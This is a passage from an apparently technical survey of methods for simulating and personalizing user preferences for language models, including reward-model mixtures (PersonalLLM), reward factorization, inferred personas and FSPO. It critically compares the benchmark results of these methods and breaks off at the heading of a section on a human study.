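A developer can simulate preferences without asking a language model to role-play a person. Many reward models already exist, and they often differ in which of several good answers they score highest. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah et al., 2025) creates simulated users by blending ten of these models in different proportions. A mixture has no age, politics or life story, so it can't caricature a demographic group, and there is no role for a safety-trained model to refuse. But mixtures are useful to a developer only if their preferences differ in the ways people's do.

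### How a mixture chooses

Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight leading chat models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each one. They used only strong models so that the answers would differ more in taste than in quality. Ten reward models then scored every answer. The score that user i gives to answer y to prompt x is a weighted sum:

Rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ × RM₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ × RM₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ₁₀ × RM₁₀(x, y)

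Here RM₁ is the first reward model's score and wᵢ₁ is the weight that user i puts on it. No weight is negative, and each user's weights add up to 1. The formula resembles the earlier weighted sum of brevity and thoroughness, but each component is now the score from a whole reward model.

Suppose three reward models score answer A at 2, 0 and 1, and answer B at 1, 2 and 1.

| Weights on the three models | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
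|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | A |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | B |
| One third each | 1.0 | 1.3 | B |

The first model scores A one point higher than B, the second scores B two points higher than A, and the third scores them equally. A user therefore picks A only if they put more than twice as much weight on the first model as on the second. The formula doesn't rescale the scores, so a reward model with a wider score range has more influence at the same weight.

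The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how even the weights are. A small α usually gives one reward model most of the weight, while a large α gives all the models similar weights and makes the users alike. In the example with three models, 48 percent of users pick A if α is 0.05, 33 percent if it is 1 and 6 percent if it is 10. The researcher therefore decides how much the population disagrees by choosing α, and can choose it without knowing anything about real people.

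Lowering α makes users differ more from one another, but it doesn't add new tastes to the population. The sum of a user's squared weights measures how far a single reward model dominates. It is 1 if one model has all the weight and 0.1 if ten share it equally. Its average across users is (1 + α) / (1 + 10α), which is 0.70 at α = 0.05, the value in PersonalLLM's main experiments, and 0.99 at α = 0.001.

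Later studies have used the lower value. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, label it "very diverse", and *PAFO* uses it to make the tastes of 100 simulated users differ more. At that setting nearly every user is a copy of one of the ten reward models, so the population has about ten tastes, however many users it has. Zollo and colleagues already saw users cluster tightly around the individual models at α = 0.01.

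### Do mixtures disagree more than personas?

Zollo and colleagues compared 1,000 mixtures with 1,000 personas by having each pick the best of the eight answers to every test prompt. The most popular answer won a majority of the mixtures on only about half the prompts, but a majority of the personas on close to 90 percent. The mixtures' picks included at least five different answers on roughly 60 percent of prompts, compared with roughly 30 percent for the personas.

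The personas were a weak test of what a detailed profile can do. They were short descriptions from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented people, and the judge was one of the ten reward models, with the description added to its prompt. Training a reward model to score answers doesn't teach it to predict someone else's taste. In effect, the test compared ten reward models with a single one given 1,000 different descriptions. The judgments might have varied more between personas if a strong chat model had been given life stories or interviews.

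Random choices would also score well on both measures. If a thousand users chose at random, every answer would get some support and there would hardly ever be a majority. Some of the mixtures' disagreement may be random in this way. One prompt in the dataset asks for five words that rhyme with "cat", and all eight answers are short lists of words such as "bat", "hat" and "mat". Most people wouldn't care which list they got, but a mixture still scores one highest. Reward models can even score the same answer differently depending on how many answers the software processes at once. Zollo and colleagues avoided this by scoring answers one at a time, but the effect suggests that very small gaps between scores mean little.

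Another part of the spread could come from a sign error. One of the ten models, from a Peking University project, is a "cost" model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The published formula adds its score like any other. If nobody reversed the sign first, users with most of their weight on this model would prefer whichever answer it rated most harmful.

Some of the disagreement is systematic, however. Mixtures disagreed more about prompts with words like "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than about questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where". They generally scored educational answers higher and very formal ones lower, to varying degrees, but only some gave higher scores to long answers or bullet points.

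### How closely do mixtures resemble the public?

Zollo and colleagues made one comparison with real people. They had the mixtures answer questions from OpinionQA, the collection of American survey answers, and measured how closely the distribution of answers matched the public's. The representativeness score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, so 1 is a perfect match. The mixtures scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study.

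Even poor predictions can score high on this scale. On a question that splits people 70 to 30, a population that flips coins scores 0.8, and one in which everyone gives the majority answer scores 0.7. The results for Americans who earn less than $30,000 also raise doubts. The mixtures scored 0.838 for this group and ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 0.833, while the much more capable text-davinci-003 scored 0.693. It seems unlikely that ada modeled this group's opinions more accurately than text-davinci-003. It may have scored higher because it spread its answers out, which raises the score on divisive questions.

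The mixtures beat the language models on 59 of 60 demographic groups, but that doesn't mean they represent those groups. The mixtures have no demographic attributes, so the same simulated population had to stand in for every group. Its scores for Black and White Americans were almost identical, at 0.833 and 0.832.

Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim to depict human behavior faithfully. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of labeled images that includes 120 breeds of dog. Telling so many breeds apart isn't a realistic task, but they argue that progress on ImageNet implies progress on real applications. By the same reasoning, a method that can learn an artificial taste from a few choices might also learn a real one.

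PersonalLLM can give misleading results even as a test of methods. In one experiment, a small chat model, Llama 3 8B, read examples of answers that a simulated user liked before writing a new answer for that user. The examples raised the score the user gave its answer, but so did examples of the user's least favorite answers, falsely labeled as liked, probably because all the examples came from stronger chat models. Correctly labeled examples helped most, so the model may have learned something about the user's taste, but some of its improvement came from writing better answers in general.

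### Preferences that no mixture can have

If all ten reward models score answer A above answer B and no weight is negative, every simulated user will prefer A, because the gap between a user's scores for A and B is the weighted sum of the ten models' gaps. Sampling more users can't produce one who prefers B. The population would include no one like the bus driver from the previous section if all ten models scored the clean tribute above the filthy roast, which they might, since reward models usually learn from pooled preferences.

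Weighted mixtures can also leave out people who like a compromise. Suppose one reward model scores three answers at 2, 0 and 0.9, and another scores them at 0, 2 and 0.9. With equal weights, a user's scores are 1, 1 and 0.9. Any other weights raise one of the first two scores above 1. The third answer therefore never gets the highest score, although both reward models rank it second.

Negative weights would let a user prefer responses that a reward model scores low. But most reward models measure general quality, so a user with a negative weight on one would probably prefer wrong or muddled answers. Negative weights make more sense when each component measures one narrow quality, because a user can then dislike length without disliking accuracy.

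### Fitting the weights to real people

The formula becomes more useful when the weights come from a real person's choices. In reward factorization, a developer uses many people's choices to learn a few base reward functions that everyone shares, then finds the weights that best explain each person's choices. With six base functions, the developer has to estimate only six numbers for a new user, so a handful of comparisons may be enough.

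*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes PReF, a method that models each user's preferences as a weighted mixture of base functions, where the weights can be negative. PReF arranges users' choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. It extracts the main patterns using singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few components, and training then refines these patterns into the base functions. To learn a new user's weights, PReF picks the comparisons that should most reduce the uncertainty about them. With simulated users, 15 such comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

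Shenfeld and colleagues then tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each judged 30 pairs of answers. PReF used the first 15 choices to set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's usual answer and a version adapted to them. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6). These judgments are valuable because they are first-person, but nobody judged answers adapted to a different volunteer, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

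The base functions in this experiment still came from simulated users, 84 in all. A language model played each one using two traits from a list of seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose or concise. The simulation thus supplied the ways people might differ, and the volunteers' choices showed where each volunteer stood on them. This seems sensible, since the model never had to predict a particular person's taste. However, a volunteer who cared about something outside the seven pairs could express it only if it overlapped with them.

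PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of responses, which PRISM doesn't provide. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used PERSONA's method to simulate judgments, 50 for each prompt. With 40 choices per user, using more than six base reward functions brought little improvement. That could reflect the number of ways real people differ, or only the number of ways the simulated users do.

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, can learn its base functions directly from real choices. It restricts each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, as in PersonalLLM. The restriction should do less harm here, because LoRe can learn opposing base functions, such as one that favors short answers and another that favors long ones. For a new user, LoRe keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the weights.

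Two later studies tested LoRe against their own variations on the idea. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for starting weights that adapt quickly to a new person, and puts extra emphasis on people who are hard to predict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) estimates each person's weights and how uncertain those weights are. The table shows accuracy on new pairs, averaged over people whose choices were in the training data and people whose choices weren't. The pooled model scores responses the same way for everyone.

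| Data | Study | Pooled model | LoRe | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM mixtures, α = 0.001 | Bose and colleagues | 86.4% | 93.8% | LoRe |
| PersonalLLM mixtures, α = 0.001 | Lee and colleagues | 90.4% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| PRISM participants | Bose and colleagues | 62.5% | 71.0% | LoRe |
| PRISM participants | Cai and colleagues | 64.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| PRISM participants | Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |
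| Workers comparing summaries of Reddit posts | Bose and colleagues | 63.7% | 66.5% | LoRe |
| Workers comparing summaries of Reddit posts | Cai and colleagues | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.3% |
| Workers comparing summaries of Reddit posts | Lee and colleagues | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |

Bose and colleagues report a large gain on PRISM that neither of the other teams could reproduce. A different underlying model might explain Lee and colleagues' result, but Cai and colleagues used the same pretrained reward model as the original study. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method carefully, so it is hard to say who is right. But even the newer methods beat the pooled model by only 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points on PRISM, where they had very little data to learn from, fewer than four training examples per participant by Bose and colleagues' count. The workers who compared summaries supplied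 between 50 and 150 choices each, and on their data LoRe helped at least slightly in all three studies.

The mixtures' choices are much easier to predict than real people's. Without information about who made each choice, the pooled model predicts 86 to 90 percent of the mixtures' choices, compared with 60 to 64 percent of real people's choices in PRISM. One reason is that Bose and colleagues built each pair from a user's highest- and lowest-scored answers, and the ten reward models apparently tend to score the same answers low. Real people's choices are also noisier. A developer who tested a method only on mixtures could easily overestimate by a wide margin how well it would work for real people.

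Averages also hide the people a method serves badly. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues found that their method was right only about 38 percent of the time for the worst-served tenth of participants, which is worse than guessing. But each person had so few test pairs that some would score this low by chance even if the method served everyone equally well.

### Mixtures or narrative profiles?

A researcher can directly set how widely preferences vary in a mixture population, while the variation among users with narrative profiles depends on the generator and is usually too narrow. Mixtures are therefore convenient for testing how a method performs with more or less disagreement, but they aren't better evidence of how much people disagree, because the researcher chose the amount of variation.

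Narrative profiles are more faithful than mixtures, or at least easier to check for fidelity, because they can describe real people, as those of Kirk and colleagues did. A randomly drawn mixture corresponds to no one, so its first-person agreement can't be measured, though a mixture fitted to a real person can be checked against that person's later choices.

Giving a model material from a real person doesn't guarantee that it will predict their preferences accurately, however. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), people used a research tool that tailored its reports to papers they had supplied, such as papers they had written or wished they had written. Language models then received the same material and six examples, and predicted which parts of the output each person would like. Every disliked item came with two liked ones, and no model did significantly better than a rule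 that always predicts "liked".

Narrative profiles are also easier to interpret than mixture weights. If a simulated retiree picks the page-long mortgage explanation, a reader can ask whether her lost savings might be the reason, though the choice could have another cause. A weight of 0.7 on a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B doesn't suggest any such reason. A mixture also can't write a prompt or complain about an answer. PReF's base functions are somewhat easier to interpret. GPT-4 read the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for each function and gave the functions names such as "Informal vs. Formal", which resembled the traits used to simulate the data.

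*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) combines the two approaches. A language model plays several personas with short biographies, and each persona rates an answer from 0 to 10 according to its own taste. A second model then learns to predict the average of these ratings by combining the scores of several specialized judges. Averaging the ratings removes the disagreement between personas before training starts.

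Mixtures need much less computation for large populations. PersonalLLM contains 83,216 answers, so ten reward models must produce 832,160 scores, but each new user then requires only some arithmetic. Zollo and colleagues could therefore add a database of 10,000 past users with almost no extra computation. With profiles, each user's judgments must be generated separately, so scoring the same answers for 1,000 users would take about 83 million judgments. Fitting weights to real people is also fast. Lee and colleagues measured 83 to 114 milliseconds per user for LoRe, PReF and a similar method, and 0.6 milliseconds for their own. The main expense is still getting people to make the choices.

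## Can a written profile be worked out from a few real choices?

A language model can write a plausible profile from a handful of someone's choices, but for real chatbot users, such profiles have so far done little to improve predictions of what they choose next. Most simulated users start with a description, which a generator uses to produce preferences. This method instead has a model infer the description from preferences that a real person expressed. Researchers can test the profile on that person's later choices, as they can with fitted weights.

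*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main difficulties. Most people leave few choices to learn from, often between 5 and 15 pairs, and those choices don't come with reasons. Someone who picks the four-sentence mortgage answer may like short answers, prefer plain words, or already know about the exceptions. Each explanation predicts something different about the next pair.

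### A reason for every choice

Models are very good at explaining choices, including choices people didn't make. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) showed models a question and two answers, and asked for a one-sentence description of a user who would prefer a particular answer. One question was whether brownies would be suitable for a school cake drive. People had preferred an answer that just says yes over one that adds that the brownies may need individual packaging. The model described a user who would prefer the first answer as someone who values simplicity, and a user who would prefer the second as a practical person who wants to know the logistics.

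The researchers checked each description by giving it to GPT-4o along with both answers and asking which answer that user would prefer. With descriptions by Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91 percent of the time. Descriptions written for rejected answers did only slightly worse than those written for chosen ones. A doctoral student who rated 80 descriptions found both kinds plausible, but thought the ones for rejected answers applied to fewer people.

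This is a good way to find out who might want an unpopular answer. Balepur and colleagues added the descriptions to preference data and trained a small model to tailor its answers to them. Ten students then wrote their own descriptions and rated the model's answers as better tailored than those of a model trained on the same data without descriptions.

It is less helpful for learning about a particular person. If a model can explain either choice convincingly, a convincing explanation is little evidence of why someone chose as they did. To be good evidence, the explanation has to predict other choices by the same person.

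### Guessing reasons and checking them

SynthesizeMe adds that check. The table shows five choices by an invented user, a man who mostly asks about his house.

| Question | Answer he chose | Answer he rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Can I fix a dripping tap myself? | Three lines: yes, and a washer costs 50p | A page on types of tap |
| Should I lease or buy a car? | Short, advises buying, gives prices | Long, weighs up both |
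| How fast should my broadband be? | Short, recommends one plan and gives its cost | Long, explains how speeds work |
| Should I replace a 15-year-old boiler? | A page of costs that ends by advising him to replace it | Two lines: it depends on its condition |
| Should our town close the high street to cars? | Sets out both sides | Argues for closing it |

The method guesses what he is like from his earlier choices, here the first three. For each choice, a language model sees the question and both answers, but not which answer he picked. It guesses what sort of person he is and predicts his choice. If the prediction is wrong, the method discards the guess. The remaining guesses might be that he likes brevity and that he wants a clear recommendation, since all three choices fit both.

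The method holds out the boiler question for checking. It then makes ten attempts, each with a different random subset of the early choices. Each time, it puts the surviving guesses into a prompt and measures how well a model with that prompt predicts the held-out choice. A prompt full of guesses about brevity leads the model to predict the two-line answer, which he rejected. A prompt full of guesses about recommendations leads it to predict the page of costs, which he chose, so the method keeps that prompt.

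The model then turns the kept guesses into a persona, such as "a practical homeowner who wants to be told what to do". Ryan and colleagues had used other PRISM users to search for the instructions for this step that produced the most predictive personas. With the persona in the prompt, the method then makes another ten attempts to find the most informative examples of his past choices. The prompt for judging new pairs combines the persona with those examples.

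On the high street question, the persona predicts that he would like the answer that takes a side, but he chose the balanced one. He may want firm advice about boilers but not about politics, and four questions about household spending could not reveal that. His choices on those four questions could also mean that he likes any answer with prices in it.

Real users often provide just as few choices to check against. The study uses the first half of each user's conversations for guessing, the next fifth for checking and the rest for testing. Its median Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, so only one or two are available for the check. If ten sets of guesses were each no better than a coin toss at predicting two choices, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one set got both right. The real sets overlap, so a lucky pass is less likely than that, but passing the check is still weak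 evidence that a guess is true.

### What the persona adds

To test the method, Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They dropped users with fewer than five pairs and had GPT-4o-mini remove questions that reasonable people would be unlikely to disagree on. They then had five language models judge the remaining pairs and dropped any that all five got right. This left 1,338 pairs from 131 Arena users and 16,705 pairs from 723 PRISM users.

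The last filter is designed to remove pairs that language models find easy, which lowers their scores. This is probably why a judge with no profile gets only 54 percent on this version of PRISM, while GPT-4 got 73 percent in the earlier test by Dong and colleagues. The filter also selects pairs that models disagree on, and people may disagree on different ones.

The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B. In the first five rows, the model acts as a judge without further training. For the last two, the researchers trained it as a reward model on many users' choices.

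| What the model used | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Demographics | 53.9% | not available |
| Inferred persona | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| Selected examples of the user's choices | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Persona and examples | 57.0% | 62.0% |
| Training on pooled choices, nothing about the user | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| Training on pooled choices, plus personas | 64.0% | 72.2% |

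The persona alone didn't help, while the raw examples helped on both datasets. The study didn't test examples from a different user, so some of the improvement might come from the examples showing what people generally like. But when He and colleagues ran that test with their annotators, another person's examples lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so some of the benefit here is probably specific to the user.

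The reward model, trained on tens of thousands of other pooled choices from the same datasets, beat every untrained judge by a wide margin without any information about the user. Adding personas raised its score by about half a point, well within the margin of error of 1.7 points on PRISM and about 5 on Arena.

Some results are more favorable to the personas. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, personas written with the tuned instructions raised accuracy on Arena from 53.7 to 59.2 percent, though each figure is uncertain by about 4 points. The full method also gained roughly 0.8 points on Arena for each additional pair a user supplied, up to the 15 tested. PRISM showed no such trend, perhaps because extra pairs there tend to come from longer conversations on the same subject.

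The personas were also rather generic. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched its participant's statement. With Llama 70B, 56.1 percent did, but 46 to 47 percent still matched when the researchers paired personas with random participants. Among the Arena personas, the most common themes were analytical depth, structured information, curiosity and accuracy, which most people would claim to want, and very few personas mentioned humor.

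A simulated user's profile should keep the person's actual choices, because in these tests a prose description written from those choices lost most of what made them useful.

### Training the model that writes the profile

An ordinary language model isn't trained to pick out the details about a person that help predict their choices. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do this with a method called PLUS. One model summarizes a user's past conversations, and a reward model uses the summary to score two new answers. The summarizer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that these scores give to the user's real choice, which is the Bradley-Terry penalty with its sign reversed. Training alternates between the two models, so the summarizer learns to include details that improve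 the reward model's predictions as the reward model learns to use the summaries.

Turning a few choices into a written profile works very well for artificial users. In one dataset, half the users prefer answers about cats and half prefer answers about dogs. An untrained summarizer sometimes wrote that a user liked "short, factual information", which was true of the examples but irrelevant. The trained one wrote that the user wanted to read about cats. For new users who liked birds or rabbits, the reward model's accuracy was about 94 percent with trained summaries and 73 percent with raw examples. In a harder dataset, where users valued either helpfulness or honesty, training the summarizer raised accuracy from 59.9 to 69.4 percent, as high as when the researchers stated each user's preference outright. With summaries by GPT-4o, a far larger model, accuracy was only 59.3 percent.

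With PRISM's real users, most of the advantage disappeared. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 participants and tested on conversations they had held back.

| What the reward model used | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 59.8% |
| Raw examples of the user's choices | 60.1% |
| Untrained summaries | 61.3% |
| Nothing about the user, but a range of scores for each answer | 61.8% |
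| The user's own survey ratings of what matters in an AI | 62.6% |
| PLUS summaries | 62.9% |

PLUS scored highest, but only 1.1 points ahead of distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which predicts a range of scores for each answer and has no information about who is asking. PLUS also barely beat a reward model that used people's answers to a short survey, so a developer could get nearly the same benefit by asking users what they want. All the personalized reward models did poorly for people who weren't in the training data.

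The summaries seemed more useful when the researchers gave them to GPT-4o as a judge. On controversial subjects, its accuracy rose from 52 to 73 percent. But the newer GPT-4.1 got 69 percent without a summary and 72 percent with one, and for new users the summaries did not change its accuracy. The summaries may have helped GPT-4o mainly by describing what people in PRISM generally like, which GPT-4.1 could predict without them. One published summary, for example, recommends "a balanced response between detail and brevity", which few people would object to. Giving the judges other users' summaries would have shown whether this explanation is right.

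### Training the model that reads it

A profile can also fail because the model reading it can't use it well. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, therefore train only the model that reads the profile. Gemini 1.5 Pro takes some of a person's ratings and writes a "value profile", a list of values that might explain them. They then train a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict people's other ratings from such profiles, and test it on people who weren't in the training data.

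They measure how much a profile contributes by how far it lowers the average prediction penalty:

usable information = penalty with no profile − penalty with the profile

Suppose the penalty is 0.60 with no information about the person, 0.50 with examples of their ratings, and 0.52 with a profile written from those examples. The examples reduce the penalty by 0.10 and the profile reduces it by 0.08, so the profile preserves 80 percent of the usable information in the examples. On four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and moral judgments, value profiles preserved more than 70 percent of this information. They also predicted ratings better than demographics did, except on political opinions, where party and ideology are strong predictors.

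This is much more encouraging than the results for SynthesizeMe's personas. The trained reader may be one reason, and the kind of judgment probably matters too. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into two groups, each with a shared profile, the two profiles kept 60 percent of the usable information about toxicity ratings. One profile described high tolerance for offensive language, and the other sensitivity to harm. For political opinions, two profiles kept 51 percent. In both datasets, eight shared profiles did about as well as giving everyone their own.

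A written profile works well when people differ mainly in one way that is easy to describe. Their preferences among chatbot answers may not be that simple. Sorensen and colleagues included PRISM in their tests, but it had too few ratings to support firm conclusions. The moral judgments dataset also needs a caveat, because its "raters" are abstract values, such as a right or a duty, not people.

### Learned vectors in place of prose

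Many personalization methods represent each user as a vector instead of a written profile. The vector is a list of numbers that training adjusts until it predicts the user's choices. Two of these methods, VPL and PAL, are often used for comparison.

Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a network to convert several of a user's past choices between pairs of answers into a point in an abstract space, with a measure of how uncertain that point is. The reward model takes the point as an extra input when it scores an answer. VPL can place a new user in this space from a few labeled pairs without retraining.

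PAL, the pluralistic alignment framework, learns a few typical tastes, called prototypes, and describes each user as a blend of them, much like the mixtures in the previous section. The prototypes have no names, unlike brevity or thoroughness in the earlier examples, and nobody knows what each one stands for.

Methods that represent a user as a vector, such as VPL and PAL, haven't clearly predicted preferences better than SynthesizeMe, which uses a written profile. On PRISM with Llama 3.1 8B, Ryan and colleagues measured accuracies of 58.2 percent for VPL, 54.2 for PAL and 55.2 for SynthesizeMe's full prompt. The pooled reward model reached 64.3 percent, but it had the advantage of training on the whole dataset before filtering. *Personalized RewardBench* tested the same methods on answers that a model wrote to satisfy or violate a user's stated requirements. Across three subject areas, VPL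 scored 58 to 67 percent, SynthesizeMe 58 to 62 and PAL close to 50. That benchmark has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt all of these methods to conditions they weren't designed for.

Vectors can also depend heavily on the topics seen in training. When Nam and colleagues switched from cats and dogs to birds and rabbits, VPL's accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 45 percent, no better than guessing. It had apparently learned which animal to favor rather than how to tell what a user likes.

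### A blind test with real people

PRISM-X compared vectors and prose by asking participants. Of its four assistants, the one adapted to each participant used a learned vector, which Kirk and colleagues call a user embedding. Each person's vector is their own blend of components shared by all users, and it goes in front of the prompt as ten artificial words readable only by the model. The researchers trained the vectors and the assistant together on the PRISM ratings.

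The table shows how often participants chose each assistant's first reply as their favorite.

| Assistant | Chosen first | Odds compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned user embedding | 31.8% | 1.46 |
| Training on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 1.31 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | 1.00 |
| Written description in the prompt | 17.7% | 0.80 |

Training on human ratings clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from other people's ratings. The embedding added a further 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Its advantage over pooled training was borderline (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests), and it wasn't significant when participants ranked the assistants after full conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already personalize a little, because people with different tastes also tend to ask about different things.

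Length explains much of the rest. Every extra 100 characters in a reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The assistants with extra training wrote about 49 characters more than the standard model, and that difference alone would multiply their odds by about 1.25. The assistant with the written description wrote about 44 fewer, which would multiply its odds by about 0.82 and account for nearly all of its penalty. These are rough figures based on averages, but the researchers' own adjustment for length supports the same conclusion. The embedding kept a significant advantage over the standard model after that adjustment, so it seems to have captured something besides a preference for longer replies.

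The comparison is uneven because the assistant with the embedding had learned from everyone's ratings and the one with the description had not. Given this and the small models and simple prompts mentioned earlier, the result doesn't show that written profiles fail in general. A fairer test would put the written profile into the prompt of the assistant trained on pooled ratings. If people preferred its replies to those of the same assistant without the profile, that would show the profile helps.

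### What a readable profile offers

The best argument for prose is that people can check it. If the invented homeowner saw "wants to be told what to do" in his profile, he could add "but not about politics". Teaching a vector the same thing would take several more choices. The homeowner could also mention wishes that had never come up. When participants in PRISM-X had a similar chance to review the instructions they had written for an AI two years earlier, 47 percent made changes, mostly small ones.

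Written profiles are also easy to transfer between models. Ryan and colleagues found that prompts built with a small Llama model could improve the predictions of a larger one, and that GPT-4o-mini could use them too. A vector usually works only with the model it was trained alongside, so a developer who changes models has to retrain every user's vector.

But a profile can be readable without accurately describing what the model does. The model reading it may respond to incidental wording, and training can make this worse. In PLUS, the two models adapt to each other, and nothing in the reward requires the summaries to keep their ordinary meaning. One published summary states what "the assistant prefers", though it is supposed to describe the user. Sorensen and colleagues left their profile writer untrained partly to avoid this problem. They also tested whether the profiles affected predictions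 in ways that make sense, by giving Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings and asking it to match them. Gemini was right 92 to 96 percent of the time on the four large datasets and 80 percent of the time on PRISM, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test used the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, so subtler edits might have less predictable effects.

A readable profile can also be unwelcome. Someone who rated a few chatbot answers may not want a paragraph about their values on file, especially if it is wrong. Sorensen and colleagues point out that several sets of values can explain the same ratings, and the model may pick one arbitrarily. A vector can encode the same guesses in a form nobody can read. In PRISM-X, people were much more comfortable with personalization based on what they had deliberately told the system, through ratings or stated preferences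 (an average of 74 out of 100), than with methods that inferred things about them from demographics, chat history or psychological traits (53).

An inferred profile falls between the two, because the choices are the user's own but the explanation is the model's. Letting people see and correct the explanation would make it more their own and provide evidence that these studies lack. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether personas matched their owners, and Sorensen and colleagues leave whether people feel well represented to future work.

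## Does training on simulated users help real ones, and does more variety help?

Training on simulated users can produce an assistant that real people prefer to the model it started from, at least for everyday recommendations. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *FSPO*. They trained a small model on simulated preferences and then had 50 people judge its answers. It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from personalization, or whether more simulated users would have increased it.

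### Practicing on invented people

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) uses simulated users to train a model to infer a user's preferences from a few choices. For each simulated user, the model gets a few of that user's choices and has to predict which of two new answers the user would prefer. After training on enough simulated users, it should be able to do the same for a real person, without needing a profile. This approach, called meta-learning, doesn't require any simulated user to match a real person.

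In symbols, training looks for the model settings θ that minimize

E_user [ E [ L(x, y₁, y₂, c | N earlier choices by that user) ] ]

Here x is the new prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, c says which one the user prefers, and E means an average, first over one user's pairs and then over users. L is the penalty for a single pair. Singh and colleagues got their best results with a penalty called IPO:

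L = (h − 1/(2β))²

h = log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

π is the probability that the model gives to an answer after reading the prompt and the earlier choices, and π_ref is the same probability under the model before preference training. So h measures how far training has moved the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. At the recommended β of 0.005, the target for h is 100. The penalty is 1,600 if h is 60, zero if it is 100, and 400 if it overshoots to 120. The Bradley-Terry penalty has no such target and always favors a wider gap, so IPO should be less likely to turn a mild preference into an extreme one.

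The reason to expect training on simulated users to help real ones comes from robotics. Engineers often train a robot in many simulated rooms with randomly varied lighting and friction, so that the real room is one more variation. This is called domain randomization, and Singh and colleagues apply it by treating each user as a different room. The simulated users can all be inaccurate as long as real users fall within the range they cover. Someone like the bus driver who wanted a filthy roast would fall outside that range if every simulated user liked polite answers.

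A test with film reviews gives some idea of how well a model handles users unlike those in its training. Some simulated users had a taste that appeared in training, such as a preference for concise reviews or negative ones. Others had two of these tastes in a combination that did not appear in training. Simulated judges preferred FSPO's reviews to those of the starting model 80.4 percent of the time for the familiar tastes and 73.6 percent for the new combinations. The model would presumably do worse with a taste unlike anything in training.

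### Where the simulated users got their tastes

The FSPO dataset has about 1.38 million examples. Most concern either reviews or explanations for people with different levels of education. The human study used another part, Roleplay, with about 420,000 examples and 1,500 personas. Each persona started from an age, a gender and a location. GPT-4o wrote the questions, including some that anyone might ask and some aimed at people with a particular trait, such as a question about retirement.

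To get answers different enough for users to disagree about, the researchers had a model list several viewpoints on each question and then answer from each one. For learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, using a recipe book or taking a class. Ten answers from one model at a temperature of 1 had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. Using viewpoints and several models lowered the average to 0.71.

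The profiles were a bigger problem, because a generator can't infer from an age and a location whether someone would rather watch a video or take a class. The researchers had GPT-4o go through pairs of answers for each persona. If the profile didn't determine which answer the persona would prefer, the pipeline picked one at random and added a sentence to the profile so that a later judge would pick the same one. Average uncertainty about a label fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a single choice between two answers, 0.64 nats corresponds to a 66/34 split, close to the 0.69 nats of a coin toss, and 0.13 nats corresponds to a 97/3 split.

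Writing invented preferences into the simulated users' profiles makes the users consistent. One profile describes a 53-year-old travel blogger who likes dark humor, prefers traditional ways of learning and worries about fast food. The profile started from her age, gender and continent, which don't imply any of these preferences.

Singh and colleagues argue that the random picks protect against stereotypes, because a persona can end up with any combination of preferences, not only those the generator associates with it. That is a fair point, and for training it may not matter that the persona isn't real. But GPT-4o seems to have made the random picks itself, so its default preference may still have influenced them. The researchers also measured how often the simulated users disagreed and regenerated data when disagreement was too high. The amount of disagreement in the dataset therefore reflects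 what they thought would be good for training, and is little evidence of how much real people differ.

### What 50 people preferred

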